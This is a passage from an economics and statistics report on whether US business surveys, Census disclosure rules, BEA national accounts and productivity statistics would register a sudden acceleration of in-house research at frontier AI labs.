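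For the workforce as a whole, ignoring how often people use AI may not lose much information. Daily use grew by 32 percent over the year to November 2025 and overall use by 31 percent, so growth in overall use was a decent guide to growth in daily use. It is a poor guide where use is concentrated. Allen suggests that a few areas, such as software engineering, might use enough AI to justify the investment in it on their own. An adoption rate could not confirm or refute this, because it counts each firm once regardless of how much AI the firm uses.

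Better survey questions can recover some of the missing information. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers how often firms use AI, what share of their staff use it, how much they spend on it and how important it is to them. The answers would help distinguish heavy users from occasional ones, but would not show whether a firm that uses AI all day is using a weak model or a strong one.

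The American form doesn't measure capability either. The supplement's questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), defines AI as software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which covers both a voice-recognition program and the best model available. Its examples of generative AI are brand names, such as ChatGPT and Claude, without versions. A firm that used ChatGPT in 2023 and now uses a far more capable successor gives the same answer both times.

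The form has no question about where the model came from. Its list of changes a firm might have made to use AI includes training staff, buying computing power and hiring consultants, but not building a model. A lab that relied on an unreleased system could say so under "other" or in a 500-character remarks box, but the law would bar the bureau from publishing the remark in any way that identified the company.

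The lab from the earlier example, whose research doubled in speed between January and March, would have answered "yes" to the main question in 2023, even under the narrow wording. The only other possible answers since then have been "no" and "do not know". In both months, the lab would also tick research and development, information technology and software coding. Its answers about revenue, prices and headcount wouldn't change either.

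One question might detect a capability gain inside a lab. It asked firms that said AI had performed tasks previously done by employees whether the number of tasks was small, moderate or large. This is the closest the questionnaire comes to measuring autonomy, and a lab whose agents had taken over much of its engineering could change its answer from "small" to "large". But the bureau asked the question only in the supplement, which ran for twelve weeks and surveyed each firm once, so there is no second answer to compare with the first.

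## Why a few AI labs do not show in survey estimates

Even if every Census Bureau survey included a question that a lab would answer differently once its research sped up, the published rate would barely move, because it averages over about six million businesses and only a handful of them are frontier labs. A separate table for the labs would avoid the averaging, but it could reveal an individual company's answers, which the law forbids.

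### From the Business Register to a published rate

The Census Bureau draws the BTOS sample from its Business Register, a database of American businesses that it compiles from tax returns, the economic census and other surveys. According to the bureau's June 2026 methodology document, the sample that ran from July 2025 to July 2026 came from the 2023 register. Staff used newer records to remove firms that had closed, but not to add firms that had opened. A lab that started in 2024 therefore could not enter the survey until the next sample at the earliest.

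Staff group the businesses by sector and state and sample the same percentage from each group, a method called proportional allocation. A frontier lab is therefore about as likely to be sampled as any other business. This suits a survey of general business conditions, but it means that most of the sampled firms are tiny. Allen notes that about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees.

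The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement Section B* puts the number of employer businesses at about 5.8 million, so the yearly sample of 1.2 million includes roughly one in five. The bureau contacts each sampled business four or five times over the year, then excludes it for at least another year. Even a lab that answered every time would provide a continuous record of no more than about 12 months.

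Firms don't have to answer the survey, and most don't. The Census Bureau first contacts a panel by letter or email, and after that only by email, which leaves out businesses whose email address it doesn't have. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) sets out plans to contact about 213,000 businesses in each two-week period of the first round and about 88,000 in later rounds, with about 26,500 answers expected each time. Allen found that the actual number was about 20,000 by late 2025, or one for every ten businesses in a panel.

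Staff then give the firms that answered extra weight to make up for those that didn't. If 100 similar firms received the survey and ten answered, each answer counts ten times. Staff make this adjustment by state and size, and then again by sector and size. The three size classes are up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more, so a lab with several thousand employees is in the same class as a web-design studio with 25. If the lab doesn't answer, the studio and other firms in the class count for slightly more, as if their use of AI resembled the lab's.

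The published adoption rate is the total weight of the firms that answered yes, divided by the total weight of all firms that answered the question. The bureau counts firms with sites in several sectors or states towards the national rate, but leaves multi-sector firms out of the sector tables and multi-state firms out of the state tables. A lab with offices in California and New York would be missing from both states' figures, and a lab whose offices and data centres fell in different sectors would be missing from the rate for the information sector. Large technology companies that run an AI lab alongside many other businesses are particularly likely to be left out of the sector tables.

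### Five labs among 6.4 million firms

When 20,000 of 5.8 million businesses respond in a two-week period, a given lab has about a 1 in 290 chance of being among them, if it is as willing to respond as other firms. The chance that at least one of five labs responds is about 1.7 percent in a two-week period and about 10 percent over a full 12-week cycle.

The labs would not show in the adoption rate even if every firm in the country answered the survey. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) counts 6,395,635 employer firms with fewer than 500 employees and 21,041 larger ones, for a total of 6,416,676. If five labs changed their answers from no to yes, the national rate would rise by about 0.00008 percentage points. The bureau publishes the rate to one decimal place, and about 6,400 firms would have to change their answers to move it by 0.1 points.

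Weighting by employment gives the labs more influence. According to the same source, small firms employ 62.3 million people, or 45.9 percent of private-sector workers, which implies a total of about 136 million. The table shows the effect, in a complete count of firms, of all five labs changing their answers from no to yes, assuming each has 5,000 American employees.

| Adoption rate | The five labs' part of the total | Change in the rate |
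|---|---|---|
| All employer firms | 5 of 6.4 million firms | 0.00008 points |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | 5 of about 58,000 firms | 0.009 points |
| All employer firms, weighted by employment | 25,000 of 136 million workers | 0.018 points |

All of these changes are well below 0.1 points. A lab inside a much larger company could visibly affect the employment-weighted rate, since a parent with 200,000 American employees would move it by about 0.15 points. But the parent's answer would describe the whole company, including its sales staff. In practice the labs wouldn't change their answers, because they would already be answering yes.

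A lab that happens to answer the survey represents about 290 firms, so it has more influence on the result than it would in a complete count. If it changed its answer, the estimated national rate would move by 0.005 points. But with 20,000 answers and a rate near 20 percent, chance typically puts the estimate off by about 0.3 points, 60 times the effect of that one lab. Only about 440 firms with at least 250 employees answer in each period, according to Allen's breakdown of respondents. One lab could move that group's rate by 0.2 points, but the typical error is more than 2 points.

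The labs barely affect these rates because each rate is a share of firms or workers. They could have a large effect on a total, such as the hours that AI agents run. Suppose a million ordinary firms each run agents for 100 hours a month, while five labs each run them for 20 million hours. Each group then accounts for 100 million hours, so if the labs doubled their use, the national total would rise by half. But statistical offices have special rules for publishing totals that depend so heavily on a few companies.

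### What the law lets the bureau publish

Title 13 of the United States Code governs the Census Bureau. Section 9, reproduced in the bureau's *Title 13*, limits the use of companies' answers to statistical purposes and restricts who may see them. It also prohibits "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment" can be identified, and it bars courts from demanding a company's own copies of its answers.

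These protections help somewhat in measuring AI labs, because a lab has less reason to refuse to answer or to give misleading answers if neither rivals nor courts can obtain them. They also bar a statistician who notices something alarming in a lab's answers from passing them to a safety regulator.

Leaving out the company's name is not enough to comply, since readers may still work out whose figure it is. Statistical offices therefore test each cell of a table before publishing it. Under one common test, the dominance rule or (*n*, *k*) rule, a cell is sensitive if its *n* largest contributors account for more than *k* percent of the total. The Census Bureau used a rule of this kind to decide which cells to withhold in the 1977 Economic Census, according to its history of disclosure rules. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a federal working paper, gives the version then used by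 the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. The agency could publish a total from a sample survey only if the total had at least three respondents and any respondent making up 60 percent or more of it had given written permission.

The *p*-percent rule tests what a competitor could work out. The second-largest company in a cell can subtract its own figure from the published total, and what remains is an upper limit for the largest company. Statisticians withhold the total if that limit is too close to the truth, which they define as:

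total − largest − second largest < (*p* ÷ 100) × largest

Suppose four labs report how many hours their agents spent on research last month. Lab A reports 55 million, B 41 million, C 3 million and D 1 million, for a total of 100 million. The cell passes the 60 percent test because A has only 55 percent of the total. But B can subtract its own 41 million from the total and conclude that A used at most 59 million, which is about 7 percent above the true figure. With *p* set at 10, the left side of the formula is 4 million and the right side is 5.5 million, so the statisticians withhold the total.

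When statisticians withhold the total for four AI labs, they usually have to withhold other figures too. If a table gave the totals for all software companies and for all software companies except those four labs, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction. Statisticians therefore blank out at least one more cell, a step called complementary suppression.

These dominance tests apply to totals, but percentages can also reveal companies' answers. If a table showed that 100 percent of five labs used unreleased models for research, every lab's answer would be public. In the BTOS, such a table would probably fail the quality standard before confidentiality became an issue, because the bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate.

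### When a table of labs would go blank

Confidentiality rules can still allow a table of AI labs. Suppose five labs use 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 million agent-hours. The largest has 30 percent of the total, and the second-largest can't closely estimate the largest lab's figure. If the largest lab doubled its use, the published total would rise from 100 to 130 million hours, and the cell would still pass both confidentiality tests.

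However, if that lab increased its use more than three and a half times while the others' use stayed the same, it would pass 60 percent of the total, and an agency with the Economic Research Service's rule would have to withhold the figure. A missing figure could mean that one lab had pulled far ahead, or that one of the others had cut back or failed to answer.

Until recently, the Census Bureau could sometimes distort a sensitive figure instead of withholding it. In its Annual Business Survey, it multiplied companies' data by random factors that averaged 1, a method called noise infusion. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce prohibited noise infusion in all its statistical products, including the bureau's, and made coarsening the preferred method, according to the *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* from the research organisation PRB. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example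 by merging categories or giving a range. Merging the labs with other software companies would hide them in an average again, and a range of 100 million to 500 million hours would conceal a doubling from 150 million to 300 million.

### Borrowing from surveys of concentrated industries

Statistical offices already measure activities that a few large companies dominate, such as business research. To avoid missing companies likely to do research, the Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics consult lists from aerospace, pharmaceutical and other industry associations, according to their *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026). About 500 of the leading companies have an account manager who contacts them directly.

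In the part of the survey that covers nonprofits, the two agencies also include some organisations with certainty: about 1,300 with known research activity and 850 with payrolls above a cutoff. Each has a weight of one, so it represents only itself. The bureau could do the same with the largest AI developers at very little cost, since it would add only a few firms to a sample of 1.2 million. This would make the national adoption rate even less sensitive to them, because a lab that answered would count as one firm instead of 290, but it would give the bureau a complete set of labs for a separate table.

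Selecting the labs with certainty achieves little if they can refuse to answer, as they can in the BTOS. The Annual Business Survey is mandatory and the bureau can rotate its topics, so it is a natural place for a module on internal use, but it is slow. The bureau first invited comments on the current version on 2 September 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Under the operations plan, the first letters would go out on 14 May 2026 and collection would close on 31 December, for data about 2025. The bureau might therefore not receive data on an acceleration in January 2025 for almost two years, and publication would take longer still.

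Such a module would need careful wording. NCSES and the bureau learned from interviews that some companies answer the same question about research differently each year, and that different parts of one company can interpret it differently. A question about the share of research "done by AI" would have the same problem. Hours of agent time, or computing power used by unreleased models, would be safer to ask about because a lab can look them up in its records. But even these would measure how much the lab used AI, not how much faster its research went.

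The Economic Census, a much larger survey of American business, publishes data on dominant companies without singling one out. Its 2022 results include tables on the concentration of the largest firms, according to the Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025). A similar table could give the four largest users' combined share of all agent-hours. That share would rise if research use at the labs grew faster than use elsewhere, although readers couldn't tell which lab was responsible. The Economic Census itself is too infrequent for this purpose, since the bureau conducted the last one in 2023 and will conduct the next in 2028, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

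Index numbers are another possibility, and the bureau already publishes some from the BTOS. For questions about whether something increased, stayed the same or decreased, it counts an increase as 1, no change as 0.5 and a decrease as 0, then multiplies the average by 100. If four labs reported that AI was doing more of their research and one reported no change, the index would be 90. The index conceals how much AI each lab uses, but a 5 percent increase raises it as much as a tripling does.

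An index of the labs' total agent-hours would show the size of the increase, but it would protect the companies' confidentiality less well. In the example with labs A to D, suppose A doubles its use from 55 to 110 and the others stay the same. The index rises from 100 to 155. If B knows that it had about 41 percent of the original total, it can calculate that its rivals' combined use rose by 93 percent, and it will have a good idea which rival was responsible.

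Outside researchers could also study the labs' answers in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility where approved projects can use confidential records. The Census Bureau typically releases no individual records from its business surveys, because large companies are easy to recognise from a few characteristics. The June order against noise infusion doesn't apply to working papers from the secure centres, according to a panel account in The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), but Title 13 still does. Researchers could check whether the labs' answers were consistent with their other records, or help design better questions, but they would find it hard to publish a result about five companies without identifying at least one of them.

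Written permission from the labs could remove this obstacle where an agency's rules allow it. If every lab agreed in advance, statisticians could publish the total even after one lab came to dominate it. Labs can already publish such figures themselves, but a survey would use common definitions and a fixed schedule. A lab that wanted to keep its lead secret would have little reason to agree, so permission is most useful if labs give it before anyone knows which of them will pull ahead.

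## How national accounts record software and research made for a company's own use

GDP is a total in dollars, so a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research counts for far more in GDP than in an adoption rate. But the lab does most of this research for its own use, so national accountants have to value something that has no market price.

Software and research that a company makes for its own use are called own-account investment. They count as investment because, like a factory, they stay useful for years. Electricity is an intermediate input because the company uses it up as it works. Accountants don't add it to GDP separately, since the price of the finished product already covers it.

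The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, did not count software as investment until 1999, or research and development (R&D) until 2013. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Moylan and Okubo, 2020) traces the change. Before 2013, BEA deducted a company's research costs from its sales, as business accountants do. The 2013 change added $396.7 billion to GDP for 2012, or about 2.4 percent of the total.

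### Adding up the costs

BEA values in-house research and software at what they cost to make. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its methods handbook, lists the costs counted for own-account software: employees' pay and benefits, the goods and services used up in the work, and a charge for capital such as buildings and equipment. The charge covers depreciation, the value these assets lose as they age, and a return on the money invested in them.

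To estimate pay, BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wages. It then halves the result because it assumes they spend about half their time on new or improved software for their employer's own use. BEA does this for whole industries, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a single company. If 1,000 programmers earn $200,000 each, their wages come to $200 million, and $100 million of that counts as investment. The figure would be the same whether they wrote all the code themselves or supervised agents that wrote ten times as much.

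Own-account software investment rose from $75.3 billion in 2020 to $97.4 billion in 2024, according to *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The 2024 figure was about a seventh of all private investment in software, which was $693.0 billion according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. Business investment in R&D is larger, at $395.8 billion in 2017, but Moylan and Okubo note that BEA no longer publishes how much of it companies did for themselves and how much they bought.

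### The same 100 dollars, recorded three ways

The BEA working paper *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses three small examples to show where AI software ends up in GDP.

In the first example, a telephone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service application with AI built in. The software firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so it adds $80 of value and its suppliers add the other $20. GDP rises by $100, all of it investment in software. Measured as income, the same $100 consists of $60 in pay and $40 in gross operating surplus, roughly what is left for the owners before depreciation.

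The telephone company could also build the application itself with the staff and equipment it already has. It would do $50 worth of research to develop the AI, then $50 worth of programming to turn it into an application. GDP again rises by $100, but half is now investment in research and half investment in software. No customer has paid anything, so BEA balances the accounts by adding $100 to the company's operating surplus.

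In the last example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' access to an AI code generator, uses it to write an application and sells the application for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, so GDP rises by $100, not $125. The AI provider adds $25 of that value and the software firm adds $75.

Highfill and colleagues advise against concluding that AI contributed only $25 to the finished application, because the tool probably also made the programmers more productive. The extra value should be in the software firm's operating surplus, but the accounts can't separate it from the firm's other profits.

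### Twice the capability for the same money

The telephone company's in-house project is the closest of the three to what a frontier lab does. Suppose a lab spends $50 million on research and $50 million on software in each of two consecutive years. In the second year, its researchers produce twice as much new capability with the help of a stronger model, but recorded investment is $100 million in both years.

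The lab could also use the stronger model to save money, or spend more for reasons unrelated to speed. In the table, one unit of capability is the amount the lab gained in the first year.

| What happens in the second year | Capability gained | Recorded investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 unit | $100 million |
| The model doubles the results | 2 units | $100 million |
| The lab gets the old results for half the cost | 1 unit | $50 million |
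| Research pays better, so the lab expands it | 3 units | $150 million |
| Research gets harder, so the lab spends more | 1 unit | $150 million |

Recorded investment halves in the third row even though the lab has become twice as efficient. The last two rows both show $150 million, but for opposite reasons, so an outsider who sees that figure can't tell a lab that is accelerating from one that is struggling.

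It makes sense to value research at cost because nobody knows what a project is worth when it ends, and many projects fail. When BEA built its first experimental account for R&D in 1994, it included failed projects on the assumption that the returns from successes cover the cost of the failures. That assumption is reasonable for thousands of companies over many years, but poor if a few labs suddenly start getting much more from each dollar than before.

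BEA already values some creative work differently. For films, books and music, it estimates the revenue a new work will bring in over its lifetime and discounts that revenue by 7 percent a year. An AI model valued this way would count for more if customers would pay more for it. But the estimates depend on industry revenue, and for practical reasons BEA records each work in the year of its release. If a lab kept its best model in-house, BEA would have nothing to record for it.

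### Is a training run research or software?

BEA has no separate category for AI products or for model training. In general, it classifies software that a company develops for its own operations as own-account software, but it counts the development of an original as R&D if the company intends to sell copies.

A model that a lab trains for the market therefore probably belongs under research. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, because customers usually buy access to the model rather than a copy, but BEA's definition of R&D also covers the development of new products. The American industry classification also supports this treatment, since its 2022 edition lists AI research as an example of scientific R&D. A coding assistant that a lab builds only for its own engineers is more like own-account software. Many models serve both purposes, and a lab may not know during training whether it will release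 the result.

Counting software originals as R&D rather than software has no effect on GDP in current dollars. When BEA made that change in 2018, software investment fell and R&D investment rose by the same amount. But the $97 billion for own-account software now leaves out most of what a frontier lab spends on making its main product, because that spending is counted under R&D.

### When a lab's researchers use its own model

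The software firm in BEA's last example paid $25 for its code generator, so there was a transaction to record. A lab whose researchers use its own unreleased model pays nobody for it, so the accounts include only the cost of running the model. If the lab buys its servers, they count as investment in equipment, and their depreciation becomes part of the cost of the research. The electricity is an intermediate input. If the lab rents its servers, the rent is an input, and the servers count as investment by the cloud company that owns them.

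Suppose a lab's research costs $100 million a month, including $30 million for servers. The lab then moves a third of those servers from ordinary experiments to running research agents. The agents may double the pace of the work, but the month's research still costs $100 million. If the lab instead runs the agents on servers worth $10 million a month that had been serving customers, recorded research should rise to $110 million, even if staff use the agents only to edit emails. If the lab had bought equivalent help from a rival for $25 million, the figure would be $125 million, and that price would at least give a rough idea of what the help was worth.

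Investment in information processing equipment and software rose from $1,194 billion in 2024 to $1,381 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. This total covers every private business in the country and includes ordinary office computers, so it can't show how labs divide their machines between customers, training and internal agents. Only the labs' own records of compute, the processing capacity they use to train and run models, could show that. GDP growth is an even weaker guide to the amount of new hardware because BEA subtracts imports, so a server from abroad adds to investment without adding to GDP.

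### Where the productivity gain is assumed

All the figures so far are in current dollars. To measure growth in output, BEA divides spending by a price index, called a deflator, to remove the effect of price changes. A doubling of capability could in principle appear in this step. If a given amount of capability cost half as much as before, an accurate price index would fall from 1 to 0.5, and $100 million of research would become $200 million in real terms.

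No index of market prices for research exists, because companies rarely sell research and no two projects are alike. The simplest substitute is the price of research inputs, mainly researchers' wages. Moylan and Okubo point out that this substitute assumes the price of research rises exactly as fast as the price of its inputs. Measured real output then grows exactly as fast as real inputs, so measured productivity growth is zero by construction.

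In an experimental account in 2006, BEA tried three alternatives to input prices. One subtracted the productivity growth of the fastest-improving manufacturing industries from the growth in input prices. Another used prices from productive service industries, such as air transportation and broadcasting, and the third used prices from the manufacturers that do the most research. R&D accounted for 2.2 percent of real GDP growth between 1959 and 2002 with input prices, and for between 4.3 and 4.9 percent with the alternatives. The higher estimates also assumed faster depreciation and higher returns. Together, these changes in assumptions roughly doubled the estimated contribution of research to growth, without any new information about the research itself.

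When BEA added R&D to GDP in 2013, it chose a price index based on input costs and adjusted for productivity. The index combines one set of input costs for firms that sell scientific research services with another for all other private industries. For own-account software, BEA averages the price of packaged software with an index of input costs, including programmers' wages. It adjusts those costs for productivity mainly by using a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) index of multifactor productivity, also called total factor productivity.

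Statisticians therefore assume the productivity gain in these figures, applying a rate measured elsewhere in the economy to research whose output they haven't measured. Suppose input costs rise by 4 percent in a year and the productivity adjustment is 1.5 percent. The price index then rises by about 2.5 percent, and $100 million of spending is worth $97.6 million in the previous year's prices. That figure is the same whether the lab doubled its speed or all its experiments failed.

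This makes the official series on own-account software easy to misread. Spending rose by 29 percent between 2020 and 2024 and the real quantity rose by 36 percent, according to FRED's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, which implies that the price of in-house software fell by about 5 percent. That fall comes from the deflator, which depends on the cost of programmers, the price of packaged software and the borrowed productivity adjustment. Nobody measured what companies' programmers produced, so the series can't show whether they became more efficient.

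The part of the deflator based on packaged software prices does respond to better products, because BEA adjusts those prices for quality. If companies sell better programs at the same price, the index falls. An unreleased model has no price, so it can't affect the index.

These choices affect productivity statistics as well as GDP, because BLS has long based its estimates of capital inputs closely on BEA's figures for fixed assets.

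### How the spending figures reach BEA

BEA gets most of its data on research from surveys by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The main source for companies is the Business Enterprise Research and Development survey, supplemented by the Annual Business Survey. A separate survey covers universities. NSF asks who carried out the research and who paid for it, and BEA generally treats whoever paid as the owner. BEA also adjusts the answers, for example by adding research in the social sciences and by replacing companies' depreciation figures with its own estimates of what their capital costs.

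NSF assigns all of a company's research to its main industry, even if the company operates in several. For its 2007 experimental account, BEA used unpublished Census Bureau data to reassign research to the industry of the site where the company did the work. This gives a better picture of an AI lab inside a large conglomerate, but a single lab is still hard to distinguish within an industry total.

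NSF's business survey first included a question about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending money on it. In the 2019 Annual Business Survey, about 0.5 percent of firms said they had sold AI technology between 2016 and 2018. Highfill and colleagues note that neither survey has consistently included questions about AI since then.

Asking the question every year would help track how much companies spend on AI research, but it wouldn't measure how much of that research is automated, because the question covers research on AI regardless of whether people or AI systems do it. A drug company that trains a small model to sort microscope images would report AI research even if people wrote every line of the code. A lab that handed its experiments over to AI agents would report the same spending as before, unless the agents changed its costs.

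Results from surveys such as the Annual Business Survey also arrive too late for BEA's early estimates. According to its 2019 handbook, BEA estimates business research in the most recent year from the R&D expenses that publicly traded companies report in their annual accounts and from data on research firms' revenue. For the latest quarter, it uses quarterly company reports and a Census Bureau survey of service revenue. The first estimate uses what the handbook calls "judgmental trends", meaning that staff extend the recent pattern as they think best. A privately owned lab publishes no such accounts, so a jump in its research spending might not reach the figures until the survey results arrive.

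BEA makes early estimates of own-account software for the current quarter by extending the series using employment in four computer industries, including software publishing and data processing. A lab that doubles its output without hiring anyone therefore doesn't raise the estimate. If software companies cut staff because agents were writing more of their code, the estimate would fall while the amount of software was rising.

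### New rules for data

National statistical offices follow the System of National Accounts, a common rulebook maintained by the United Nations and other international bodies. The current American accounts follow the 2008 edition. A new edition, released in 2025, counts data as an asset when an organisation produces them for its own use, which is the change most relevant here. Under the 2008 rules, which already covered databases for sale, a company that built a database for its own staff appeared to have invested less than a company that built the same database for customers. The UN's target for countries to make the change is 2029 to 2030.

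Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, describes BEA's proposal to value data at cost, as it does software and research. BEA estimates the share of each occupation's work that goes into producing lasting data, mostly from the skills that employers list in job advertisements. The share is 10 percent for software developers, 40 percent for data scientists and 90 percent for data entry keyers. BEA multiplies these shares by pay, then scales up the result to cover other costs.

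On this basis, American investment in data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. These figures are very sensitive to what the statisticians decide to include. An earlier estimate of the business sector's investment in 2021 was $186 billion (Santiago Calderon and Rassier, 2022), which is less than the newer estimate for 1997. The newer figures also include government, which explains part of the difference, but a gap of that size is a reason not to read much into the level of any estimate built from costs and shares of working time.

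The new data asset will reveal little about AI labs. BEA plans to leave out data that companies produce in the course of research, because the R&D figures already include the cost of producing it. That would exclude most of the training data and practice problems that a lab makes for its next model. The price index for data also includes a productivity adjustment equal to the five-year average growth of total factor productivity in two industries, data processing and computer programming. Averaging across these industries and over five years would smooth away a sudden gain at one lab.

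Counting the data companies produce for their own use as a capital asset will raise measured economic growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024, according to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*. Measured productivity growth will be slightly lower, because some of what was counted as productivity gains will be counted as growth in capital.

BEA's accounts don't treat AI as a separate asset. Highfill and colleagues regard it as something companies produce by investing in research, chips and software, and its value is included in theirs. Statisticians could publish AI as a separate line within software, which would make spending on it easier to track. But because the line would measure spending, a lab that doubled its results on the same $100 million budget would still be recorded at $100 million.

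### Would a separate account for AI help?

Highfill and colleagues also consider a satellite account, a set of supplementary statistics that regroups parts of GDP around a theme. For example, BEA used one to estimate that the digital economy made up 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. They suggest that an AI account cover chips, software, computer and data services, and research. Statisticians would have to agree on a definition of AI, estimate how much of each product category counts as AI, and then work out which industries produce that share.

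The second step is the hardest. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and official job figures for data scientists include people who don't work on AI. BEA could buy data from private research firms or take revenue figures from the public filings of companies such as Nvidia, although those filings don't always separate American from foreign production. New questions on government surveys would be better, but Highfill and colleagues expect them to take many years.

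A satellite account could show how much the country spends on AI research and whether that spending is growing faster than the rest of the economy, both of which are hard to find in the present accounts. The usual statistical confidentiality rules would still apply, so a table dominated by a few labs might have gaps.

A satellite account could be more useful if BEA also used it to experiment with prices, as it did for R&D in 2006. Statisticians might track what it costs a lab to reach a fixed score on a set of research tasks, and use that cost as the deflator instead of researchers' wages. If the cost halved, the same spending would count as twice as much real investment, a gain the present method doesn't record. A test score is a narrow measure of capability, and statisticians would have to replace the tasks as models became too capable for them. They would also need scores and costs for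 unreleased models, which only the labs could supply.

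## Whether productivity statistics would register faster research inside AI labs

A lab that gets twice the results from the same staff and servers has become more productive, so productivity statistics seem a natural place to look for faster research. The broadest is total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians calculate its growth as a remainder, using a method called growth accounting. If an economy's output grows by 3 percent in a year, and its labour and capital, weighted by their shares of income, grow by 1.4 percent, TFP has grown by 1.6 percent.

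The remainder covers millions of businesses. How far one lab's gain can move it depends mostly on the lab's size.

### What one lab adds to the total

The economist Charles Hulten worked out the relationship in a 1978 paper, *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs*. To a first approximation,

rise in aggregate TFP = productivity gain in one activity × (sales of that activity ÷ GDP)

Suppose a steelmaker with sales of $30 billion becomes 1 percent more productive. It can make $300 million more steel from the same inputs. In an economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, that is a gain of 0.001 percent. Under Hulten's theorem, this gain equals the firm's productivity improvement multiplied by its ratio of sales to GDP, known as a Domar weight. The calculation doesn't require knowing who buys the steel or what they make from it.

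A lab doesn't sell its research, so its research spending has to stand in for sales. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot, or about 0.064 percent of GDP. Growth accounting uses logarithms, so a doubling counts as a 69 percent gain. If OpenAI had doubled the productivity of all this research, aggregate TFP would have seen a one-time increase of about 0.04 percent.

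The effect would be larger if several labs doubled together. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. An estimated two-thirds or more of its compute bill in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). $100 billion is therefore a reasonable round number for the leading labs' combined research budget. That is a third of a percent of GDP, and a doubling at all of them would raise TFP by about 0.23 percent.

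These amounts are small compared with the usual errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its first estimate of quarterly labour productivity growth by up to about one percentage point. Those figures are annual rates, which multiply a one-quarter jump by about four. Even so, a doubling at one lab within a single quarter would add less than 0.2 points, and a doubling at all of them about 0.9 points, for that quarter only. A change of definition can have as large an effect as a doubling at one lab. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) estimates that counting companies' own data as an asset would lower average TFP growth by 0.021 points a year from 2002 to 2024. Two years of that reduction would cancel the 0.04 points added by a doubling at one lab.

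### Where the approximation breaks down

Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (twice the inputs produce twice the output). It is also an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for a change as large as a doubling.

The formula can overstate or understate the gain. If the rest of the economy has no use for extra research, the doubling only frees half of the $100 billion for other purposes, a gain of 0.17 percent instead of 0.23. Even free research would then save at most a third of a percent of GDP. If companies instead find many new uses for cheaper research, they will spend a growing share of GDP on it, and the gain will be larger than the formula implies.

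Much of the economic literature on automated research is about the first possibility. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a line of work in which AI could in principle produce ideas without people, but growth is still limited by whatever is hardest to improve, whether that is a sector of the economy or a single step in the research process.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to correct the theorem for such effects. In one study of AI's likely impact, the corrections were relatively small in most cases. But that study covered ordinary firms using AI to cut costs over a decade, so it is weak evidence that the corrections would also be small for a research process that doubles in speed and might double again.

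### Gains that appear later, in other firms

Perfect accounts would record the 0.04 percent in the year of the doubling. Actual accounts would record less, probably nothing, because statisticians value in-house research at cost. Samuels and colleagues describe the same problem in its purest form for government, where statisticians also value output at cost, so TFP growth is zero by definition.

The theorem also leaves out the gains from using the research. Better models may eventually help a hospital or an insurer do more with the same staff, and that could be worth far more than the lab's research budget. Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces knowledge such as software and research, and a downstream sector, which uses it. An upstream improvement first has a production effect, which Hulten's formula captures. The use effect comes later, as downstream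 firms invest in the new software or machines.

Both effects start small if the technology is a small part of the economy. The British steam industry had a Domar weight of only 0.2 percent between 1760 and 1800, and steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. By 1830–60 the weight was 3.4 percent and the contribution 0.29 points. Lab research, at around 0.3 percent of American GDP, is now about where steam was in the eighteenth century, but it is growing much faster. If research budgets tripled every year, the rate You gives for OpenAI's compute spending, they would reach about 3 percent of GDP in two years. That growth can't be counted on, but the labs won't necessarily stay this small.

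The use effect may also be weak even when the research goes very well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. Research can speed itself up with narrow capabilities alone. Improving an algorithm, unlike running a hospital, is often a well-defined problem with an answer that a computer can check, and computers already beat people at many such problems. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate without output accelerating too. The paper calls the clean split between narrow and broad a strong simplification, since progress on checkable tasks would also help with mathematics and much of coding, and might spill over further. It finds little direct evidence of how much GDP rises when capability does.

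### The productivity J-curve

When firms start using a new technology, measured productivity may fall at first. *The productivity J-curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives the standard explanation, which is that the reorganising and retraining the technology requires are investment, but statisticians mostly don't count them as such.

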